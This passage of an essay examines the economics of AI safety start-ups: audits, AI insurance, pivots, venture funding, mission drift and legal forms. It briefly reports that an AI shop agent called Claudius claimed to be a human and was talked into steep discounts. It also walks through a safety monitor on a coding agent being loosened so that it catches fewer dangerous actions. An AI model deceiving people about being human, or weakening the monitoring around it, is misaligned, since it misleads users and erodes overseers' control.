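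Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, so the companies will probably turn to firms they already know. Desai also objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the work or what counts as independence. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly evaluator, and a careful new evaluator might lose business to a cheaper and less thorough competitor.

Trade groups whose members might face audits have a similar complaint about the state laws. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. BSA, a software industry group, thinks California should build on national and international standards that are still developing. Both groups have an interest in delay, but Desai, who wants the work to go ahead, also thinks the standards are missing. OpenAI and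 Anthropic supported all three state laws. They may value outside checks, or they may expect to pass them easily and want their competitors to face the same cost.

### Insurers

The kind of AI insurer that one of Podar's readers imagined in 2023 now exists. Ralston's fund has invested in the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. AIUC also has a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Desai says it combines an established examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

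Insurance can give businesses a financial reason to buy safety, because insurers can charge less to cover safer systems. Suppose a business uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $150,000 to cover it. If better safeguards halve the chance, the expected loss falls by $50,000 and the insurer can reduce the premium by the same amount. The business should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for the safeguards and the tests that show they work. A few insurers could therefore create thousands of customers for a company that does the testing.

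Insurers can only set such prices if they can estimate the chance of a loss, and new AI agents have little history to learn from. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. An insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about 100 claims a year. But if all of them use the same AI model, a flaw in it could lead to 10,000 claims in a week. An insurer worried about this will charge more, limit what it pays or refuse to insure some risks.

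Payout limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent severe harm. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $50 million or $50 billion of damage. It will still want to prevent both accidents, but it won't spend more to prevent the larger one. A law could change this by requiring labs to carry much higher cover, though insurers might not be willing to provide it.

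AI insurance is therefore a promising way to pay for testing ordinary business systems, but much less promising for preventing catastrophes. Neither Ralston nor Desai gives figures for how many policies AIUC has sold or how often its certificates lower premiums, and those figures would be the best evidence that the idea works.

### How large could the market become?

People who predict a large market for AI safety often have something to sell in it. Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry, and argues that AI will need similar protection before customers trust it. He doesn't forecast a figure for AI safety, but a market a tenth the size of cybersecurity would be worth $30 billion a year. That would require 300,000 businesses paying $100,000 each, or ten labs paying $3 billion each. A market anywhere near the size of cybersecurity would therefore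 have to consist mostly of security for ordinary businesses, and a founder can infer very little from it about demand for research on severe risks.

More states may legislate for AI audits in 2027, but that year looks too early for audit sales. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex in September that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she expects other states to follow California. However, Illinois doesn't require its first audits until 2028, and California may not have criteria for recognising auditors before then. Most paid work in 2027 will probably come from the White House accord and from labs preparing for Illinois's requirements. A start-up that helps a lab prepare by designing its safeguards could become unsuitable to audit them a year later.

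Apart's earlier prediction that auditing for regulators would be pivotal in 2024 and 2025 was also premature. No American state required outside audits of large frontier developers until Illinois passed its law in July 2026. A company that started in January 2024 with two years of funding and waited for those audits would have run out of money six months before the law passed and two years before the first audit.

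## Why is it hard to find a workable idea, and to change it?

A company that set out in 2024 to sell audits would have needed something else to sell before the first laws passed. Many start-ups have to change what they sell, and their founders expect to replace a first idea that fails. To find a better one, they need quick, honest answers from many possible customers, which AI safety founders rarely get.

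### How start-ups usually find an idea

The standard advice from Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Ralston used to run, is to launch a product right away, even a mediocre one, then talk to its users and keep improving it (Ralston, 2017, *YC’s Essential Startup Advice*). The first customers may take a lot of manual work. Airbnb's founders photographed their early customers' homes themselves, which improved the listings and taught them what those customers wanted. Ralston also thought ten customers with an urgent problem were worth more than a thousand with a passing annoyance.

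In *How to Get Startup Ideas*, Graham (2012) advised founders to look for problems they have themselves, because then they can be sure the problems exist. He wrote that by far the most common mistake is to solve a problem nobody has.

If the product fails anyway, the founder's chances of finding another depend partly on the idea space, Y Combinator's term for a class of closely related ideas, such as software for hospitals. In a talk transcribed in Sozai's *How to Get and Evaluate Startup Ideas*, Jared Friedman of Y Combinator gave the example of Fivetran, which built a data-analysis tool that companies didn't want, then failed to sell the same companies a different tool. Each attempt taught the founders more about what those companies needed, and eventually they found a product that sold. Friedman calls such a space fertile, because a founder with the wrong idea can probably find a good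 one nearby. Podar made the opposite claim about AI safety when he called its idea space infertile.

### Testing ideas against a future problem

Graham's advice is hard to follow in AI safety, because nobody has lived through the disasters that worry founders most. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the evaluation company Andon Labs, wrote in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (2025) that most of the problems lie in the future, so it is very hard to know whether you have made something people want. He compared the market with antivirus software, which became a huge business once personal computers were widespread in the 1980s. Someone selling it ten years earlier would have had no customers to learn from.

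Slow feedback also limits how many ideas a company can try. Suppose it has enough money for two years, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. If testing an idea takes three months, the company can try eight, and the chance that at least one works is 57%. If each test takes a year, it can try only two, and the chance falls to 19%.

Some ideas can be tested cheaply, though. Søren Elverlin's company, AISafety.com, planned to automate office work using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in exchange for data that might help alignment research. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) explains why the company closed. A reader asked Elverlin whether he could have done the customer's work by hand first, to find out if anyone would pay. He thought this might have been feasible, and that the company could then have failed faster.

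Founders can also start from a problem that exists today. *AI safety needs startups* argues that AI infrastructure security has clear gaps, and that commercial pressure keeps researchers focused on what the field needs. This is good advice for someone with a security product, though sales won't show whether the product could contain a much more capable model.

### Why a pivot leads back to the same people

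Fivetran's founders could fail twice and try again because many companies need data tools. An AI safety company that sells to frontier labs has perhaps ten possible customers. If the labs turn down its evaluations because they would rather build their own, they will probably turn down its monitoring software for the same reason. Selling to ordinary businesses would give it more customers, but its work might then do less to reduce the risks it was founded to address.

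Founders now have more related ideas to try than when Podar wrote. *The case for AGI safety products* names companies that make tools for inspecting models' inner workings, test models' hacking abilities, insure against AI risks or attack AI systems to find their faults. Having more options helps a founder whose product was wrong, but doesn't help much if the real difficulty was getting labs to buy from a small outside company.

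A further problem for non-profits is that the people who use their services usually aren't the people who pay for them. Arkose tried to draw experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research, and spoke to 311 of them one to one between December 2023 and June 2025. According to *Arkose is closing*, 52% gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those, or about 126 people, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Those who replied may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.

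Arkose had users who valued its work, but no funder would pay for it to continue. Over its last year, it applied to all the major funders of this kind of work. Unlike Fivetran's founders, who learned something from each refusal, Arkose got very little feedback, and often none. Its staff could only guess that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior people off. With little money left, they chose to close instead of redesigning the project to suit funders who hadn't told them what was wrong.

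Changing legal form can also cause delays. Coordinal Research wanted to build a platform on which a researcher could describe an experiment and AI agents would carry it out. In 2025, while the Long-Term Future Fund was considering its application, Coordinal switched from a for-profit plan to a non-profit one. The fund, which didn't support for-profits, learned of the switch too late and rejected the application, so Coordinal had to wait for the next round. Later that year Coordinal found an investor and became a company.

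### Andon Labs

Andon Labs is an example of a successful pivot. Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023 as Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and it went through Y Combinator in early 2024. Its first idea failed, but three weeks after changing course it had revenue from AI safety evaluations, which eventually made it easy to raise money.

Petersson admits that they hadn't found a concrete idea, but they had found a customer they could build things for, largely through introductions from people in AI safety. The Y Combinator community brought them their second big customer. He found that competitors shared information much more freely than in other industries, because they wanted the same thing for the world. The field's small size limits the number of buyers but can make them quicker to reach, at least for a founder who already knows the right people.

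His answer to having few customers was to charge more. A customer who wants the product will negotiate before giving up on it, and in AI safety there is often no other supplier. This should work up to the price at which a lab would rather build the product itself. But custom work for a few customers is hard to expand. Friedman warned founders about businesses that need highly skilled people to serve each customer, because they can't grow without hiring many more such people.

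Since then, Andon Labs has become known for letting AI agents run small businesses. It had an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts. The company also makes benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Vending-Bench 2 measures how well a model manages a business, and Butter-Bench covers robot deliveries in the home.

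In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. The rent alone is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, or $270,000 in total. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a second experiment, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona.

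The shop seems to have done badly. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that it had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the start-up. The founders say they never expected it to make much money, and want to find out how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. The shop could serve both purposes, since interesting mistakes are good publicity for a company that sells tests.

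The main business sells mostly to AI labs, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of how it is doing. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists a team of eight, so the pivot has produced a small company that has lasted. The company does not appear to publish its revenue.

### What it costs to build

Coordinal's investor gave it $125,000. It spent more than half on computing and contractors, which left at most $62,500. Split between two founders in the San Francisco Bay Area over six months, that is at most about $5,200 a month each. Early in 2026 Coordinal spent about $30,000 on computing in a single month to test its system on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. It had free credits for Amazon's cloud service, but Amazon's usage limits kept it from using them for these tests.

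Its remaining founder concluded that a small grant can be worse than none, because it keeps people going without paying for the work. This seems right for a platform that needs a lot of computing and several kinds of engineer, but less so for a training programme, which can try out a small version on $100,000.

Expertise is expensive too. For long periods one person managed the organisation, did the research engineering and built the cloud systems, work that would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. Elverlin's team struggled with more ordinary technology. They knew parts of Microsoft's cloud service less well than they had thought, and got mixed results from the freelancers they hired to help.

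Most founders can access good models by paying for each use. Coordinal's tests and Andon Labs' shop both ran on Claude models that Anthropic sold to the public. But to test a model before its release, an evaluator needs the lab to grant access. Andon Labs says its collaborations with labs let it see frontier developments up close. A newcomer has no such relationship, and may struggle to earn a lab's trust without having tested an unreleased model before.

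### When the next model does the job

Many AI start-ups sell software that makes another company's model better at some task. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of research tasks alone, and a start-up's software raises this to 60%. If the next model completes 65% alone, customers have no reason to keep paying unless the software improves that model too.

New AI products and models repeatedly matched or overtook Coordinal's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, overtook an early version of Coordinal's agent software. It later gained a feature much like a tool Coordinal's founder had written to manage parallel work. Coordinal also raised its average RE-Bench score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, but newer models soon matched or beat its results, so there was little point in building on them.

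Elverlin's company faced the same threat to its product, because Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. Model progress also undermined his research. He had been studying office tasks that GPT-3 got wrong. In one, a customer with a very profitable order asks for delivery by a date that is just out of reach. A human would bend the rules to win the order, but GPT-3 wouldn't. Elverlin thought such failures might reveal a general inability of language models to reason strategically. His experiments with GPT-4 suggested instead that GPT-3 hadn't been capable enough.

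Evaluators are better placed, since every new model needs testing. But they have to keep making harder tests, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Andon Labs predicts on its Y Combinator page that by 2027 the only software needed around a model will be the protocols that align and control it. If so, safety could be one of the few software businesses left, unless the labs include those protocols with the model.

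Fast progress also creates ideas. Friedman tells founders to look for things that have only recently become possible or necessary, and security for AI agents is a good example. A founder who finds such an opening may have only a year or two before a lab fills it.

### Could the project do harm?

Someone with a promising idea may also hesitate to try it for fear of making AI more dangerous. Jacques Thibodeau, Coordinal's other original co-founder, raised this in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025) after going back and forth on the question for three years. People gave him opposite opinions of the same idea, and sometimes one person changed their mind within a month. Critics would say that an organisation doing evaluations was doing the labs' work for them, or that automating safety research was really capabilities work. Thibodeau thought founders then tended either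 to take a safer path, such as independent research, or to start a company that avoided the important problems, while others followed their instinct and built the controversial thing anyway.

Elverlin was so opposed to advancing AI capabilities that he kept his company as secret as he could, which made it much harder to find customers and raise money. A founder who is keeping a company secret can't easily follow Ralston's advice to launch at once and talk to users.

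Some warnings about doing harm are too broad to be much use. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as saying that even alignment research affects policy, possibly for the worse, and that safety workers might do harm just by annoying the wrong person. He may well be right, but these risks apply to nearly anything else a founder could do, including working at a lab.

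Kidd's reply that most safety ventures are too small to do serious harm is more helpful. One of Thibodeau's readers went further, saying that almost all start-ups are good for the world and that the harmful ones are mostly trying to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. According to this reader, people in AI safety are unusually likely to start such companies because they expect these technologies when most other people don't. Another reader first claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done net harm, but then limited this to general-purpose frontier AI companies and said that narrow products with almost no chance of accelerating progress were probably fine.

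A small company can still cause harm if larger ones can copy its idea. If three people found a much better way to automate research, labs with thousands of engineers could use it within months. So Kidd's argument is strong for a chatbot filter and weaker for a product like Coordinal's. But the labs were soon ahead of Coordinal anyway, which suggests it did little to speed them up.

### What founders said when they closed

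Friedman advises founders to find out who has tried their idea before and ask what the hard part was. In AI safety, they won't find much written about earlier attempts.

Elverlin, who gives one of the most detailed accounts, stopped after 18 months because his main customer wouldn't commit, Microsoft looked likely to outcompete him, and the research data was unpromising. The customer, a large company, had paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project and was very satisfied. Then its own automation department started a competing project, and the person responsible for the purchase spent a month claiming to have no time to decide. Elverlin had invested about $55,000 of his own money and taken no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund had given $50,000, knowing he estimated a 60% chance of failure. The fund is now shutting down and passing on its remaining money, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

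Coordinal's remaining founder gave up in early 2026, after parting with two co-founders and watching a friend fail to work out how to use the product. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience. The founder regretted attempting too much and showing the work to almost nobody, and thought the RE-Bench tests should have come six to ten months earlier.

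Other accounts of closures mostly mention money. Arkose said it was closing for lack of funding, and a commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* thought that was the only reason that group, which helped newcomers enter the field, had closed. The founder of RAISE, an earlier education project, had also run out of money, but *RAISE post-mortem* adds that the founder was tired and had come to think the project was less important.

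Lack of funding doesn't explain much by itself, because funders turn projects down for many reasons and, as Arkose found, may not say which one applied.

Nobody seems to have counted the closures or collected founders' accounts of them. Zurek guesses that a few dozen organisations at most start each year. If 30 do, and a third eventually fail, about ten would close each year. Only a handful of founders have explained in public what went wrong, and they may not be typical. Founders who plan to ask the same funders for money again have good reason to keep quiet, and those with investors or confidential contracts may not be free to explain. It is also easier to write that funders said no than that nobody needed the project, so these accounts may exaggerate the importance of money. Elverlin and Coordinal's founder, however, were frank about their own mistakes. Petersson's essay has the opposite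 bias, because he wrote it after his pivot had worked.

Arkose and the founder of Coordinal have both invited people with similar plans to contact them. Doing so may be the best way to learn what their posts leave out.

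## What does a founder gain and lose by taking investors' money?

Coordinal planned to be a company, switched to a non-profit and then became a company, all within about a year. Other AI safety founders also hesitate between the two. Foundations that make grants want the work to do good, while most investors want the company to become valuable enough to sell at a large profit. Only some safety work can satisfy both.

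### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund raises money from institutions and wealthy people and buys shares in perhaps 30 young companies. It gets its money back at an exit, when one of the companies is bought by a larger firm or lists on a stock exchange. The managers typically charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep about 20% of any profit. If a $100 million fund gets back $300 million, they keep $40 million of the $200 million profit, but if it gets back only $100 million, they earn just the yearly fees.

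Most of the 30 companies will fail or sell for little, so the fund looks for companies that could each repay the whole $100 million. Suppose it buys 20% of a start-up, and its stake falls to 15% when the start-up later issues more shares to other investors. For that 15% to be worth $100 million, a buyer has to pay about $667 million for the company.

Few companies that work only on severe AI risks could sell for that much. If buyers pay ten times yearly revenue, a price of $667 million requires revenue of about $67 million. That is more than twice the $30 million a year that audits of ten frontier developers might bring in, and twelve times what the people in McAleese's count would spend on software tools if each spent $5,000. A company selling chatbot protection at $40,000 a year would need about 1,700 customers, which is hard but possible. So a founder who takes a typical fund's money will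 probably end up selling to ordinary businesses.

A safety company can also do well and still disappoint its investors. A company with $3 million in annual revenue and a steady profit could employ ten people for decades. But if it sold for ten times its revenue, or $30 million, the fund's share would be only $4.5 million.

The fund and the founder may also disagree about when to sell. Suppose a larger firm offers $60 million for a start-up that has a 10% chance of growing to $700 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Refusing is worth $70 million on average. The fund can afford to refuse because it has 29 other companies, and its $9 million share of the sale would help it much less than a chance of $105 million. By refusing, a founder with 30% of the shares would give up a guaranteed $18 million, face a 90% chance of getting nothing, and probably lose the safety work as well.

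### Investors who specialise in safety

A small fund needs a smaller exit than a large one. For example, a $10 million fund that owns 15% of a company recovers its money if the company sells for $67 million. Some investors also accept a lower profit if the company does useful work.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo Research's first investment round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and SAIF, the fund that Ralston founded (Apollo Research, 2026). More investors wanted to take part than the round had room for. SAIF has also backed the insurer AIUC. Macroscopic can support a project whether or not it becomes a company.

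Sympathetic investors reduce the pressure to grow but don't remove it. A fund that raised its money from other people still has to repay them. It may also be too small to help later on. If a company needs $50 million to expand, a $10 million fund can't supply it, and the founder will have to ask investors who care less about safety.

### The case for a company

The fullest argument for companies is *AI safety needs startups*, an essay that BlueDot Impact published in March 2026. One of its authors was building an AI safety company, and BlueDot runs a programme for founders, so both had an interest in the conclusion.

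The essay first argues that companies can raise far more money. It puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, more than 300 times the total grants on Manifund's list for that year. It adds that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. That comparison is out of date, since Coefficient Giving now gives more than five times as much. There are still far more venture investors than grantmakers, so a company that loses one backer can look for another. But most of the $190 billion is not available to a company with a small market.

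Companies can also give their staff shares, which non-profits can't. An engineer who owns 1% of a start-up when it sells for $100 million gets $1 million, which may make up for several years of earning less than a lab would pay.

BlueDot also values revenue as a test of whether the work is useful. A research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers that its ideas matter, even if nobody uses them. Dave Orr, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, made the same point about non-profits, whose results are hard to measure and whose funders respond only once a year. This argument is good for products that protect the buyer but much weaker for protection against disasters, because few buyers have a reason to pay for that protection, however well it works.

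Another argument is that a company can build a safety method into something its customers already use, while a researcher who publishes one has to hope that a lab adopts it. BlueDot compares this with card payments, which pass through several firms that can each catch fraud. An AI agent's action may likewise pass through several companies' software before it takes effect. Once a safety product exists, governments can also require companies to use it.

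BlueDot's historical examples include WhatsApp, which gave billions of people encrypted messages, and Cloudflare, which started by speeding up websites and came to protect many of them from attack. BlueDot acknowledges that these companies had to be large to do this. A safety start-up would first have to become large too, and would face the most commercial pressure while growing.

Finally, a successful company makes its founders and early staff rich enough to fund other safety projects. People who made their money from Facebook, Skype and Anthropic have already done this on a large scale. These examples show that founders may give generously, but since none of the three companies sold only safety, they don't show that selling safety can make anyone rich.

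In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, expects automated safety research to need perhaps $10 million to $100 million worth of computing at a single organisation in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that investors would supply it faster than foundations. He also thinks that founders who care only about profit would start too late, because they would wait for customers to ask for protection, which has to be built before the first disaster if the risk is catastrophic.

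Hobbhahn's argument depends on today's products teaching people something that still applies to much more capable systems. He gives the example of access controls, since those that stop a dishonest employee from stealing data may also restrain an AI agent working against its users. He says that someone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory should reject his argument. He would keep theoretical research and most governance work in non-profits, because customers would push organisations doing that work towards something easier to sell.

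### How customers can change the work

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, recommends trying a non-profit first. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?*, she accepts that grants distort an organisation's choices, but thinks the effect is slight because most funders also want to improve the world, whereas customers usually want to improve their own lives straight away. She argues that more money and faster growth don't help if they take the organisation in the wrong direction.

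A product that slows its customers down is especially hard to keep safe. Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and a monitor stops 20 harmless ones. If an engineer spends three minutes checking each, the customer loses an hour a day. The founder could make the monitor less strict, so it stops only 5 harmless actions but misses 10% of dangerous ones instead of 2%. The customer would save 45 minutes a day. If the agent attempts one dangerous action a year, the change would cause one extra miss every 12.5 years on average. Customers would therefore thank the founder for the time saved long before anyone noticed the lost protection.

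Hobbhahn fears "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling tests of whether a model is safe, then discover that labs pay more for tests of how capable it is, or for simulated tasks to train it on. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because a founder can almost always argue that the more profitable choice will help safety later, for example that capabilities work might pay for a larger safety team. Sometimes that is true, which makes it harder for the founder to notice when it's only an excuse.

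One of his readers thought a founder should build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team, since most successful start-ups change direction at least once. This could work, but by then the company would have customers, staff and investors who came for the first product. A founder who intends to return should at least agree a date and a budget with the investors before taking their money.

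Companies also have a reason to keep their results secret, since a competitor could copy a published method. BlueDot answers that secret research is better than none, provided that companies bring new people into the field instead of hiring them from non-profits. Teichman's and Zurek's findings on the shortage of experienced staff make that condition doubtful. BlueDot also notes that Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, which saved an estimated million lives. But Volvo could still sell cars, whereas a start-up whose only product is a way to detect deceptive models would be giving away the only thing it sells.

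*Don't default to nonprofit* argues that non-profits, like companies, tend to drift towards whatever their funding rewards. In the comments on *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, one person expected investors to press a company for money once it was large enough to do much good. Another doubted that this pressure was much stronger than the pressures on a non-profit. A reader of Woods's post thought the typical new non-profit achieves nothing, while the typical AI company makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. If that is right, a founder who isn't sure of success should prefer a non-profit, but the reader offered no data.

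### Anthropic and Mechanize

People who worry about mission drift, the gradual abandonment of an organisation's original purpose, most often mention Anthropic. Its critics say that a company founded for safety now helps drive the race for more capable models. A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* who defended BlueDot's argument agreed that Anthropic was clearly speeding up frontier AI development, but thought it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

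A commenter on *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gave a more specific defence, citing two of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic refused the US Secretary of War's demand to remove safeguards, although it risked losing a $200 million contract and being labelled a "supply chain risk". It also gave a small group of partners early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them.

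The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle. It doesn't address the main criticism, which is about how fast Anthropic develops its models. Whether that criticism is fair depends on whether other labs would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Anthropic also had to raise enormous sums to train frontier models, so its history may not be very relevant to a 20-person company that sells monitoring software.

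Three former staff of the grant-funded Epoch AI set up Mechanize to automate all work. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* that this would create abundance, and noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Mechanize sells frontier labs simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and receives a grade that helps train it.

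*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the announcement caused a backlash well beyond AI safety. Critics within the field objected that people who had built their expertise with safety funding were now using that expertise to speed up AI. Some asked whether an organisation whose views change should return money to its donors. Defenders replied that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI catastrophe for some time, and that Epoch had set out to understand AI and had not promised to make it safer. One investor in Mechanize was far more worried about labs building superhuman researchers than about AI that does ordinary jobs. The company's listed backers include Marcus Abramovitch, who had questioned the need for more AI safety grantmakers.

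Mechanize is weak evidence that investors corrupt safety companies, because it never claimed to be a safety company. It does show how easily people can use the same skills to test models and to train them. Someone who can design a test of whether a model can do a job can also design tasks that train it to do that job, and labs will pay a lot for such tasks.

*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Google was in talks to pay over $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. $1.5 billion is about 80% of the grant money that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. Earlier in the year, Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. According to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, the deal has closed, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers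 have joined Google DeepMind. The summary does not give the final price.

It is still unclear how often safety start-ups drift away from safety work. The person defending BlueDot's argument had often heard that they do, but didn't know of enough examples to call it a pattern. A company has little reason to announce that it has stopped working on safety, so the few famous cases could be all of them or a small fraction. Someone could check by comparing what safety start-ups sold when they first raised money with what they sell three years later.

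### Selling the company

An AI security company's most likely buyer is a larger security firm. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. A sale like this can bring a start-up's protection to many more businesses, because the buyer already has the customers. But the buyer also owns the research and decides whether the team can keep publishing it. Nobody seems to have compared each team's publications before and after its sale, which would show how much the public loses.

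Labs often prefer to hire a start-up's best people and license its technology rather than buy the company. In May 2026, for example, Google DeepMind recruited more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, including its chief executive. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports a payment of $80 million to $90 million. Contextual AI had raised $80 million in one round two years earlier, so even if the whole payment went to the investors in that round, they would have made little or no profit.

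These deals don't need a review by American competition regulators, because the lab doesn't take control of the company. A senior Justice Department official has called attempts to avoid such reviews a "red flag", so this kind of exit may become harder. The licences are often non-exclusive, so the start-up can still sell the same technology to others, though that may be worth little once the people who understood it have left.

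Selling the company to a lab is hardest to justify when the company is an evaluator. Once a lab owns it, the evaluator can no longer give an independent opinion of that lab's models, and other labs will hesitate to show it theirs. A founder who wants to build a lasting independent evaluator should therefore be wary of any investor who needs an exit within ten years.

### What the legal form protects

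The legal form determines what the directors must do and who can take them to court if they don't. In the United States, safety organisations mostly choose between these three:

| Legal form | What directors must do | Who can enforce it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Use its money and property for its charitable purpose | State attorneys general and the tax authorities | Redwood, METR |
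| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Balance shareholders' profit, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose | Shareholders | Anthropic, Apollo, Luthien |
| Non-profit with a commercial arm | Serve the charitable purpose in the non-profit, and the company's shareholders in the commercial arm | Attorneys general for the non-profit, shareholders for the company | OpenAI |

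A non-profit can charge for its work, but it can't sell shares or pay its profits to its founders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can do both. Its directors may choose a safer product over a more profitable one without breaking their duty to shareholders, but the law does little to make them do so. It doesn't set how much profit they must give up. In Delaware, where many start-ups register, only shareholders, not customers or the public, can sue over how directors balance profit and safety. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares.

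OpenAI has tried all three forms. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 added a commercial arm, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's new structure*, that this arrangement didn't let its board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance its mission.

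An open letter described in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring of OpenAI and protect its charitable purpose. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, when the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation (Landymore, *OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit*). According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, the non-profit gave up its claim to the unlimited profits above the cap on investors' returns in order to attract more investment. If a $10 million stake now becomes worth $3 billion, the investor keeps all of it, whereas the non-profit would have received $2 billion under the cap. In return, the non-profit got a large stake in the company.

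Apollo's change was smaller and more careful. It began in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity, and later received $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy for general support. When it became a PBC in January 2026, an outside firm valued the intellectual property the new company wanted, and the company paid the non-profit that amount. This keeps the value of past donations in charitable use, as long as the valuation was fair. Apollo had warned funders from the start that it might make this change. Donors still fund its governance work and some of its research.

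Apollo has also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, holds the third seat. The board now has three members, so the other two can outvote him. If it grows to six, the two independent directors could still lose four to two. They can object publicly or resign, which might worry customers who chose Apollo for its independence. Apollo has kept publishing since the change. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access to a lab as the lab's own employees, which labs may not welcome. This is encouraging, but the company is less than a year old.

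Luthien, a small organisation developing products for users of AI coding agents, also became a PBC in early 2026. It wanted to move faster than grants allowed, and had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profits. Its founders' shares carry seven votes each, so the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders. Luthien's charter allows an outside body to appoint a director to guard the mission, but the founders have put off filling the seat and have set no deadline.

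A founder who wants such protections should put them in place before raising money, when investors have the least power to refuse them. A founder who doesn't yet know whether the work will sell could instead use an arrangement that Hobbhahn proposes. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would then become an investment or a donation, depending on what the founder had learned. This arrangement might have suited Coordinal in 2025.

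## How do the obstacles combine, and what gets built as a result?

A new organisation needs a founding team, money, its first employees and somebody who will use its work. All four are scarce in AI safety, and a founder who lacks even one usually makes little progress.

### Four things at once

Suppose a planned venture has a 50% chance of getting each of the four things it needs, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a funder guarantees the money, that rises only to 12.5%. Raising all four chances to 80% brings it to 41%, so moderately improving all four helps far more than guaranteeing one.

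The multiplication also limits how much extra money can increase the number of ventures that start. If half of all founders could already raise enough, guaranteeing funding for everyone would at most double that number, and if 80% could, it would add at most a quarter.

The biggest flaw in this model is that it treats the four chances as independent. A founder with a strong reputation finds it easier to raise money, and both make it easier to hire people and to get a lab to return a call. If half of founders are well connected and have a 90% chance of getting each thing, and the other half are newcomers with a 10% chance, the average is still 50%. But 66% of the well-connected founders get all four, compared with one newcomer in 10,000. Overall, 33% of ventures come together, five times as many as before, and well-connected founders start nearly all of them.

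Guaranteed money helps much less in this version, raising the overall rate from 32.8% to 36.5%, because most well-connected founders could raise money anyway and the newcomers still lack the other three things. Some links also work in the opposite direction. For instance, large grants to established organisations may make it harder for a young one to hire.

The model leaves out repeat attempts too. A founder with a 6% chance each time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, though few can make that many. The model also gives only the share of attempts that succeed, not the number of people who try, which more money might increase.

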